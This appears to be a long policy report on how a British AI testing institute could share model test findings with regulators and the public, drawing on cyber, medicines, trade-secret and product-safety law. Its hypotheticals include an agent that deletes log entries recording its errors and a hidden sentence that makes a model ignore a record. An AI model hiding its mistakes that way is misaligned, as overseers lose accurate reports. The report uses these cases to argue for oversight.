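British AI developers have no equivalent duty to report a dangerous model to a regulator. If Parliament gave AISI the NCSC's consent rule and nothing else, a developer could tell AISI about a fault and then prevent any regulator from hearing of it.

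Lewis Silkin wrote in 2023 that the memorandum's effectiveness "remains to be seen", and there still seem to be no published figures on whether more companies approached the NCSC because of it.

### The American testing center

AISI's American counterpart also relies on companies' cooperation. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has no founding statute. For most of its recent history it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the government renamed it in the second half of 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name. Its job is to be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

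Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

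An executive order the following month gave security agencies the leading role. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), classified tests measure a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted. Developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

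Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling sector regulators or the public what the tests find. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and distribute fixes. A rural hospital could receive a fix this way without learning which model found the flaw. This arrangement works for flaws in ordinary software, but not for a flaw in the hospital's own AI model, which only the developer can fix.

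In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order mentions "use" requirements, which suggests some restriction on use, but outsiders can't tell whether it bars enforcement.

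The center's position has been unstable. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary in August that one head of the center had been forced out after four days and another had resigned after three months. He also objected that the center had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

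The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the center's website, where NIST lists an item on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, open for comment until 22 February 2027. The center may have resumed publishing, or the report may have meant only certain kinds of research.

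Members of both parties have proposed a firmer legal basis for the center. In June a House committee approved a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In October Sen. Maria Cantwell, a leading Democrat, published principles that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A statute could protect the center from sudden changes of name, leadership and purpose, but it would help regulators only if it also named them as recipients.

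### Sharing among the companies

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies fund to work on safety. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models, including prompts that defeat safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, for example in weapons development or hacking.

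Firms share this information with each other voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, information about security flaws, and improved safety methods. The Forum says this helped members make their models safer, but does not report how much they shared or how quickly.

The agreement makes it harder for a company to claim that details of how someone got past its filter are too commercially sensitive to share with regulators, since it is willing to show them to a rival and a public authority doesn't sell AI. The company could still object to publication, because sharing a trade secret confidentially with a rival doesn't necessarily end trade-secret protection. It could also object to telling a regulator because a regulator, unlike a rival, can fine it.

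### Whether regulators frighten companies away

The argument that legal protection leads companies to share more comes mostly from companies and their representatives. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November to renew the 2015 Act. Frontier Model Forum (2026) likewise argues that clearer legal protections would encourage responsible sharing about AI. These groups know what worries their members, but their members would benefit from legal protection even if they shared nothing more. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that experts in a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also favour a long renewal.

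The American figures can't show whether the bar on enforcement affects how much companies share, because the 2015 Act combines it with protection from lawsuits. Even a steep fall in sharing during the lapse wouldn't have shown which protection mattered to companies. To test the claim about regulators, a government would have to remove one protection and keep the other.

AI developers also differ from hacked companies because they would be reporting dangers in their own products, whereas a hospital that reports an intruder is a victim and is mainly describing somebody else. Developers have more to fear from a regulator, so the cyber evidence may understate how much disclosure would deter them from reporting. But shielding their reports would also harm the public more, because a developer's report may be the only evidence of the fault.

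Publicity alone has not ended cooperation so far, as Anthropic's response to AISI's incident report showed. But no British regulator had tried to fine Anthropic over that incident, so the case doesn't show how a company would respond to enforcement.

A power to compel information would change the argument for a shield, because developers could no longer lawfully withhold a model or its test results for fear of a regulator. Engineers' untested suspicions would remain hard to demand, as they are in the EU. A shield for such suspicions would be worth having, and regulators would lose less from it because they could demand the rest.

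Parliament should therefore be wary of granting the shield first and leaving the power to compel for a later bill. Even if it grants both, another White House request like September's could keep a model from AISI.

### Four partial protections

Suppose engineers at an AI company tell the institute that their agent for managing telephone networks may be hiding its mistakes. The institute runs 300 trials, and in 21 of them the agent deletes log entries that record an error. Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises network operators that use this agent. Parliament could protect the developer in several ways and still let Ofcom receive some of the information.

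| Protection | What Ofcom receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | Everything at once, but not for enforcement | Ofcom may know of a fault it cannot penalise |
| Consent | Whatever the developer approves | The developer can block bad news |
| Delay | Everything after a fixed period | Operators keep using the agent in the meantime |
| Findings without raw material | The result of 21 in 300 and the test conditions | Ofcom needs more evidence to prove a case |

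A use restriction has to specify whether a regulator may follow up leads from the protected information. After reading the engineers' warning, Ofcom might use its own powers to demand the operators' logs. If the law allows this, the developer may feel it has little protection. If the law forbids it, telling Ofcom could be worse than saying nothing, because the developer could later claim that any investigation grew out of the protected warning. A sensible compromise would stop Ofcom from using the engineers' words as evidence but let it collect the same facts independently.

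Requiring consent to share what the engineers volunteered is reasonable, but it is much harder to justify for the result of 21 in 300, which the institute produced itself. The NCSC's promise doesn't raise this problem in the same form, because the NCSC mostly learns about an attack from the organisation that suffered it.

A delay gives the developer time to repair the agent before anyone can exploit the fault. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often allow 90 days for this. But an agent that hides its errors can do damage even without an attacker, so the law would need an exception for faults that are already putting users at risk.

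Sharing only the findings would protect the engineers' candour without giving their employer a veto. Ofcom could tell operators the same day to keep a second log that the agent cannot alter, without knowing why the agent deletes entries. It could penalise an operator that ignored the warning by relying on that operator's own records, but to penalise the developer for breaking a binding rule, it would need the trial records or a power to demand the developer's records.

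## European medicines: publishing trial reports with secrets removed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union and advises the European Commission on whether companies may sell them. EMA publishes much of the evidence that companies send it, whereas cyber security agencies try to win companies' trust by keeping their reports confidential. In the first year of its publication policy, EMA published more than a million pages. A company can propose blacking out passages that contain its secrets, but EMA decides which ones to black out.

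### How a trial report becomes public

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted Policy 0070 in October 2014 and published the first reports two years later. According to EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), the policy aims to let the public scrutinise decisions about medicines and to let researchers use the data. For each medicine, EMA publishes the company's summaries of the clinical evidence and its full report on each trial, including the trial's plan and statistical methods. EMA has postponed a decision on publishing individual patients' data.

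EMA waits until the Commission has decided on a medicine before publishing the trial reports, which protects officials from outside pressure during the decision. It also publishes the reports if the Commission refuses the medicine or the company withdraws its application, so a company can't hide a disappointing trial by withdrawing.

An early version of EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* describes how the company and the agency settle the redactions:

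1. The company sends EMA a copy of the reports and marks every passage it wants to remove as commercially confidential. It gives its reasons for each one in a table.
2. By day 10, EMA checks that the tables are complete. It sends back any that repeat the same vague reason throughout.
3. EMA assesses each proposal. It may ask for clarification once, and the company has about a week to answer.
4. By day 47, EMA tells the company which redactions it accepts.
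5. The company agrees in writing by day 54 and supplies the final version by day 74. If it disagrees, EMA makes a formal decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's General Court.

A company that goes to court can also ask the judges to suspend publication. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025), EMA then publishes the reports but leaves out the disputed passages until the judges have ruled on the suspension. EMA now aims to publish within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on a new medicine.

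Information counts as commercially confidential only if it isn't already public and its disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. EMA presumes that clinical data generally do not qualify. It rejects a redaction if the information is public or common knowledge in the field, if readers need it to understand the trial or the medicine's safety, or if the company's justification is too vague or irrelevant. Companies cannot redact side effects as commercially confidential, even those from trials of uses that EMA has not yet considered.

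The guidance also gives examples of inadequate justifications. One company argued that it had spent a lot of time and money developing a method, and another argued that readers might get a misleading picture of the product's safety. An AI developer would probably make both arguments. In California, where the developer makes its own redactions, no official would routinely check them.

### What companies tried to remove

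The first year's results are in EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018).

| Commercial redactions in the first year | Companies proposed | EMA accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications affected, out of 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents affected, out of 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Individual redactions | 454 | 109 (24%) |

The accepted redactions affected 134 of 1.3 million pages, or 0.01%. They mostly covered the exact composition of a product, details of laboratory methods, and future development plans. About half of the 345 proposed redactions that EMA rejected concerned information that was already public, which companies had evidently not checked before claiming secrecy.

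The 0.01% figure makes the reports look more complete than they were, because it excludes redactions made to protect patients' privacy. Companies blacked out all the case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients, in 27 of the 38 applications that contained them. In 11 applications, companies removed side effects throughout the trial reports on privacy grounds. These passages would be far more useful than a supplier's contract to a researcher judging whether a drug caused a patient's illness. EMA now tells companies to anonymise the narratives instead of removing them by default.

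Companies can also keep confidential information out of their trial reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior Janssen official's advice that this is the safest way to prevent its publication. Drug companies can leave out only so much, since EMA needs enough evidence to approve the medicine.

Official control doesn't guarantee good redactions either. When the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, questioned EMA, the agency accepted on 19 of 76 points that it should not have redacted the information, according to BioWorld's *EMA in major climbdown on data transparency*. Some of that information was readily available elsewhere in the same document. EMA blamed the number of documents and the pressure to release them quickly.

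EMA doesn't publish its assessments of proposed redactions, so readers cannot see why it accepted a particular redaction. As Pink Sheet (2015) reported, anyone who objects has to make a separate request under the EU's access-to-documents law. An AI institute could do better by printing a short reason beside each redaction.

Drug companies still want more information to count as confidential. Their European association, EFPIA (2024), told regulators that its members consider all manufacturing information confidential, including analytical methods and the formulation.

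### Suspension and restart

EMA stopped publishing most new reports at the end of 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam after Brexit and needed its staff for other work. The pandemic then prolonged the pause, though EMA made an exception for COVID-19 medicines. Publication resumed in 2023 for medicines with new active substances. In May 2025 EMA extended it to all other new applications and to new uses of existing medicines, except for generics and other near-copies. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports 5,370 documents from 92 applications that year, about the same as in 2024.

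Henry-Eude's presentation *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (2025) linked the policy to a provision of EU medicines law on the "appropriate level of transparency". The 2024 proposal for the British institute uses almost the same words. That wording allowed EMA to publish over a million pages in one year and to suspend most publication for nearly five years. A British statute that relied on it would leave the institute equally free to stop publishing whenever money or staff ran short. It would be safer to specify which reports the institute must publish and by when.

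### The two rulings of January 2020

People can also request specific documents from EMA, whether or not Policy 0070 covers them. Two companies went to court to block such requests. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep confidential the main trial report on Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health wanted the same for toxicology reports on Bravecto, which treats ticks and fleas in dogs (Mills & Reeve's *No general presumption of confidentiality*).

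EMA had redacted some passages of the reports and planned to release the rest. The companies argued that it should have presumed the entire reports confidential. On 22 January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in both cases. According to the CJEU's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an agency may presume that certain classes of document are confidential, but it never has to and can always examine a document passage by passage, as EMA had done. According to Bore's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (2020), the judges disagreed on this point with their Advocate General, who advises the court.

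A company that wants to keep a passage secret must identify it precisely, explain what the data are and what they are for, and show how disclosure would be likely to harm its commercial interests. A general warning that rivals might misuse the data is not enough. The company must also give its explanation before the agency decides. PTC had not told EMA which passages would harm it if disclosed, and the courts refused to consider witness statements that the companies produced later. However, Sidley's *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020) points out that the harm does not have to be "serious". A company with a specific and credible explanation could therefore protect a fairly minor interest.

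The rulings leave the choice to the agency, which limits their benefit to the public. EMA wanted to examine the reports and release most of them, and the court let it. An agency that preferred secrecy could still try to rely on a general presumption of confidentiality. To get the same result from an institute less willing to publish, Parliament would have to require it to consider each passage separately.

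The cases were also slow. In November 2015, EMA decided to release the documents, and in March 2017 the CJEU upheld a suspension of their release during the litigation (Brennan, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Denies EMA Appeal to Release Documents*). The final rulings came more than four years after EMA's decision. Most AI models would be obsolete by then, so a developer could win in practice just by obtaining a suspension. Britain could reduce that advantage by giving a tribunal a few weeks to decide and letting the institute publish the undisputed pages meanwhile.

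### Whether outsiders found anything

More than 3,600 people used EMA's website in the first year and downloaded documents over 80,000 times. In mid-2017 EMA surveyed its users and received 131 replies. Of these, 62% came from people connected with the pharmaceutical industry and 14% from academics. Industry users said they wanted to see how other companies had handled redactions and to monitor competitors. Of the 100 respondents who had looked at the data, 75 found them useful.

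These figures show that people read the reports, but not that anyone found a danger regulators had missed. When EMA reported on the first year, it had only recently asked a group of experts to examine whether researchers could successfully reanalyse the anonymised data. Under the policy, EMA encourages researchers to send it any new analysis before publication, especially if the analysis might call for regulatory action. EMA could therefore count such cases, but neither its first-year report nor its summary of 2025 gives a number.

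Publication might still make companies and regulators more careful, because they know that others can check their work. AI tests may also be easier to check than drug trials. Someone who doubts a test of a publicly available model can often run a similar one the same day, if they know the model's version and the test conditions. Few people can afford to repeat a drug trial, though they can reanalyse its data.

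### The same procedure for a model test report

Suppose the institute wants to publish a report on a model that summarises patients' records for doctors. The testers gave the model 400 invented records, and 26 of its summaries left out a serious allergy. The developer asks the institute to remove five passages.

| Passage | Developer's reason | Decision under EMA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Result of 26 in 400 | Readers might get a misleading picture of the model's safety | Publish |
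| Maximum length of record the model can read | Competitors could use it | Publish, because the developer's website already gives it |
| How the developer chose its medical training data | A named rival could copy a new technique | Remove |
| Planned features of the next version | Competitors would learn of them early | Remove until the features are public |
| A sentence that, if hidden in a record, makes the model ignore the rest | Attackers could use it | No rule fits |

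EMA's procedure would handle the first four passages well, but Policy 0070 has no general exception for information that could help an attacker, such as that in the fifth. An AI statute would need such an exception, and the institute should decide when it applies, because a developer might call any embarrassing result a security risk.

The exception could be temporary. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance on the implementation’* (2025) includes new guidance on temporarily redacting interim results from trials that are still blinded, meaning participants do not know who is receiving the drug. Similarly, the institute could withhold the hidden sentence until the developer had fixed the model.

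However, blacking out the sentence in a public file would be risky. In 2017 EMA published a set of reports in which readers could see through a redaction. A member of the public noticed the next day, and EMA removed the files within hours. EMA judged the risk to patients negligible, but a few hours would be long enough for attackers to copy a working method. The institute should keep such material out of the publishable report. EMA also makes users promise not to identify patients or use the reports to get a competing drug approved, but an anonymous attacker, unlike a drug company, has no good reason to keep such a promise.

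EMA's reviewers know where to look for secrets because trial reports follow an international template. Model test reports have no such template, but the institute could create one with a separate annex for everything the developer supplied in confidence. The institute would also have much less to review than EMA, which averaged about 24,000 pages per application in the first year. The main reason for redactions in medicines is to protect patients' identities, which would not be necessary if the testers used invented records.

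The institute would find it harder than EMA does to publish its full test method, because a developer could use the details to prepare a model for the test, and a drug can't be prepared for a trial in this way. The institute could publish the test conditions and a few sample questions, then release the rest once it stops using them.

EMA's timetable would also be too slow for AI models. A medicine usually stays the same for years, so a report published four months after the scientific opinion is still useful to doctors. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then, and a hospital might learn little about the new version from the 26 missed allergies. The institute could save time by settling the redactions during testing. EMA already advises companies on proposed redactions before they formally submit them. It has also begun a trial with Canada's health ministry in which one agency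 reviews the documents and both publish them. AISI and a foreign counterpart could share the work in the same way after a joint test.

EMA's power over companies is the hardest part to copy. A company cannot sell a new medicine through EMA's approval procedure without submitting its evidence, and every company complied with the publication policy in its first year. The EU's AI Office also has legal power over developers, but the AI Act generally requires it to keep their information confidential. AISI has no comparable power. If it overruled a developer's redactions, the developer could follow the Janssen official's advice and leave out the technical explanations next time, or withhold the model. Until Parliament gives AISI the power to compel access, it would be wiser for AISI to apply EMA's publication procedure only to results it produces itself, and to publish a developer's confidential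 explanations only if the developer consents.

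## American court cases on trade secrets as property

American companies built many of the advanced models that AISI tests, and American law treats a trade secret as a kind of property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", so a public body that publishes a company's secret may have to pay for it. This rule binds the American center that tests models jointly with AISI, but not AISI itself. Developers may raise similar arguments in Britain, where courts apply a European human rights rule that protects possessions but leaves governments wide latitude.

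### Monsanto and the three periods

The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data on its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. It sued because the EPA wanted to show some of the data to members of the public and rely on it when judging rivals' applications.

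The judges accepted that the data were property if they were trade secrets under the law of Missouri, Monsanto's home state. Publishing a secret destroys that property, because its value lies in competitors not having it. But whether publication amounted to a "taking" depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the answer varied with when Monsanto had submitted the data.

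| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would publishing a trade secret be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish data that both it and the company considered trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years' exclusive use, but the EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No |

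A laboratory report submitted in 1975 could therefore support a claim for compensation, but an identical one from 1979 could not. Monsanto objected that the 1978 law forced it to give up its property to sell its products. The judges answered that the company knew the terms and had kept submitting data. Such terms are lawful if the company is aware of them and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

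Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period and thought that publishing those data would also be a taking. Under the reasoning in her dissent, an institute that says nothing about confidentiality could commit a taking if it later decides to publish.

Monsanto could not stop the EPA from publishing, even for the middle period. The Supreme Court held that the lower court was wrong to block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. It also left Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs.

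The 1978 law treated safety data differently from manufacturing processes. The EPA could not reveal the processes unless its head first found this necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It also could not give the safety data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent. An AI statute could distinguish test results from engineering details in much the same way.

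The promise an institute makes when it receives material matters most. If the access agreement commits the institute to keeping everything confidential, a later disclosure law will conflict with that commitment. AISI already holds material it received under voluntary agreements, so a British statute should specify whether it covers that material or only material received after the statute takes effect.

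Monsanto also received a valuable benefit, permission to sell pesticides, in return for its data. A developer that volunteers a model for testing gets advice but no licence, so it is less clear how an American court would apply the ruling. The developer could argue that it never traded away its secrets. The government could reply that a company free to refuse testing has even less reason to complain about terms it accepted.

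### The federal secrecy offence and the records exemption

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for American officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The offence covers formal agency decisions to disclose as well as leaks. Because the Act prohibits only unauthorised disclosure, the Monsanto judges held that it was "not a guarantee of confidentiality".

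Congress can authorise disclosure by statute. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make that regulation. The American testing center has no founding statute, so its staff might struggle to find a law that lets them send a developer's secrets to a bank regulator.

Section 1905 can also cover information that officials discover through their agency's own "examination or investigation" if it concerns a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. A test score would rarely fit that description, though a tester's account of how a misuse filter works might.

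Requests from the public come under a different law, the American Freedom of Information Act. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing the commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court abandoned that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop received in food stamps. Lower courts saw little competitive harm to the shops, so they ordered the department to release the figures. A grocers' trade association appealed and won 6–3. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under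 an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

A developer can prove that it kept a document private much more easily than it can prove competitive harm. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding a document, but courts disagree about what that requires after Argus Leader. If Britain replaced its own commercial-harm test with the American one, the public would find it much harder to obtain what developers had supplied to an institute that routinely promised confidentiality.

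### xAI's challenge in California

California's AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and how it cleaned the data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general on 29 December 2025, and the next day published a limited summary that it said revealed no secrets.

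xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods. In one example, a company that trains a model on legal documents finds a less obvious source that its rivals have missed. Once they learn of the source, they can use it too. xAI explained that its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can see only the datasets they need, for as long as they need them.

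Relying on Monsanto, xAI argued that the right to exclude others is central to owning a trade secret, so a law that forces publication takes the property outright. Alternatively, it argued that the law upset its reasonable expectations because California had previously protected such secrets. It also cited a 2002 ruling in which another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing cigarette ingredients. That law let the state publish each brand's ingredients if doing so could reduce health risks, so the ruling shows that a good public purpose doesn't always defeat a property claim.

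On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but required xAI to identify its own secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its own were unique or meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

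The EU's highest court had demanded similar precision from drug companies in 2020. American courts can accept the details of a secret under seal, so a developer can describe it precisely without making it public. The legal research group LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which also made xAI's claim harder to believe.

The ruling is provisional. The judge found that xAI was unlikely to win "based on the Complaint as pled", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), so a more specific complaint might succeed. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them. LawAI describes such protections as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, though they may reduce transparency.

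### The free-speech argument

xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. American courts judge such laws by tests of different strictness. xAI wanted the strictest, which few laws survive. California replied that the summaries were commercial speech, meaning roughly information for people deciding whether to buy or use a product, and that a more moderate test applied.

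The judge agreed with California. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest without being more extensive than necessary. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he thought consumers might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model's training included medical data. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because evidence might show that the summaries did little to help consumers or that the law demanded too much. For now, he also rejected xAI's complaint that terms such as "dataset" were too vague.

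xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

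Outside groups supported the state in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers do not have to hand over datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. xAI prefers a comparison to the formula for Coca-Cola, according to Swift's *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (2026).

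A statement that a company used licensed news articles seems more like the label, while an exact mixture of sources and quantities seems more like the formula. Much depends on how much detail "high-level" requires. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

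An institute that publishes its own findings largely avoids the free-speech problem because it doesn't force the developer to say anything. A law that makes developers publish their own safety reports is more open to a free-speech challenge. The Ninth Circuit also distinguishes laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government, so requiring developers to send detailed reports to an institute may be legally safer than requiring them to publish those reports.

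### Whether regulated companies can expect secrecy

A case about drug prices could also change the property rules for AI. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report price and cost information to the state, which may publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. A trial judge held that publishing them would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), partly because companies in Oregon had no reasonable expectation of absolute protection. Oregon had not published any trade secrets, so the case concerned its power to do so. One judge dissented on free-speech grounds.

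The drug industry's association took the case to the Supreme Court, asking whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets (PhRMA, 2026). In June the justices asked for the federal government's view. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) takes this as a sign that the Court was considering hearing the case.

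AI developers could argue that they differ from drug and pesticide companies, which have worked under detailed regulation for generations. A developer that built its datasets in 2022 could hardly have predicted AB 2013. Each new disclosure law weakens that argument, because companies that build models afterward know the rules in advance.

### Notice before naming a product

A safety agency can face long delays even when no trade secret is involved. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees products such as toys and household appliances, may publish about an identifiable manufacturer. The restriction covers the agency's own findings and its answers to records requests. It normally works as follows:

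1. The CPSC sends the manufacturer a summary of the information and allows it to comment, at least 15 days before publication. Until 2008 the period was 30 days.
2. The CPSC takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act.
3. If the manufacturer disputes the accuracy and the CPSC still wants to publish, it gives at least five days' further notice. The manufacturer can ask a court to block publication.

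The CPSC can shorten the notice if it finds that public health and safety require this. Stricter limits apply to the hazard reports that companies must file about their own products.

Critics often cite the Rock 'n Play, a reclining infant sleeper that Fisher-Price began selling in 2009. In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents about inclined sleepers after reports of infant deaths, but did not name a brand. On 5 April 2019 the agency and Fisher-Price issued a warning that named the Rock 'n Play and cited ten deaths since 2015. Three days later Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, using data that the CPSC had accidentally released with manufacturers' names. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April. By January 2023 the CPSC knew of about 100 reported deaths in the product, at least eight of which happened after the recall.

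Consumer groups blame section 6(b) for leaving parents without the product's name for so long. The rule was probably not the only cause, since the CPSC could have tried its emergency exception. The deaths after the recall show that naming a product doesn't get it out of every home, and the figures can't show how many infants an earlier warning would have saved. But a parent who owned the sleeper in 2018 could have stopped using it if the warning had named it.

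Manufacturers defend the rule because a correction rarely repairs the damage from a false warning. In 1973 the CPSC mistakenly included products from Marlin Toy Products, a small Wisconsin company, on a list of banned toys. Marlin had already fixed them, but shops cancelled orders and the company laid off most of its workers. Industry groups also argue that companies report problems earlier when they know the agency won't publish unverified allegations. The Marlin case is a good reason to check facts with a manufacturer, but it doesn't justify a 15-day wait before every warning.

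Giving the developer two or three working days to reply before publication would catch most factual errors in an AI institute's findings, such as the wrong model version or a filter that testers had switched off. The developer should not be able to extend this period by objecting. If a fault is already harming users, the institute should warn them at once and publish the developer's reply when it arrives.

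### Sorting what an institute holds

Among the material an institute may hold, the strength of a trade-secret claim varies widely.

| Holding | Trade-secret claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased or closed model | Very strong | A rival with the weights could run the model itself |
| Training methods | Strong if specific and unusual | General techniques are common knowledge |
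| Safeguard design | Strong for engineering details, weak for a general description | Rivals could copy the details |
| Test scores | Weak for the institute's own, stronger for a developer's unpublished results | A score rarely reveals how to build the model |
| Incident facts | Usually weak | They describe events, and outsiders often know them already |

A developer loses its trade-secret claim to a model's weights if it posts them for anyone to download. If the weights are still secret, an institute has no good reason to publish them, since no bank or regulator needs them to understand a warning. Testers can often work without holding a copy, which removes the risk that they will leak it.

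The xAI ruling matters most for training methods. The statement "We filter our data carefully" would not identify a trade secret, but a description of a new procedure for finding and removing dangerous biology papers might. A developer could also protect the signals that trigger its safeguard filter, though not the fact that it has one.

A developer's unpublished test results are harder to classify. A series of failed experiments may have commercial value because a rival could learn from it which approaches to avoid, but a rival would learn very little from a single figure for how often a finished model gives dangerous advice. The institute can usually describe what the model did in an incident and who was affected without revealing any confidential engineering that explains why it happened.

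The source of the information also matters. For example, a developer might give the institute an internal report showing that its filter missed 30 of 600 harmful requests. The institute might then write 600 requests of its own and find that the filter misses 72. The developer supplied the first figure, perhaps under a promise of confidentiality, and such a promise mattered in both Monsanto and Argus Leader. The institute produced the second figure itself, so it can publish the 12% failure rate without revealing that the developer had measured 5%.

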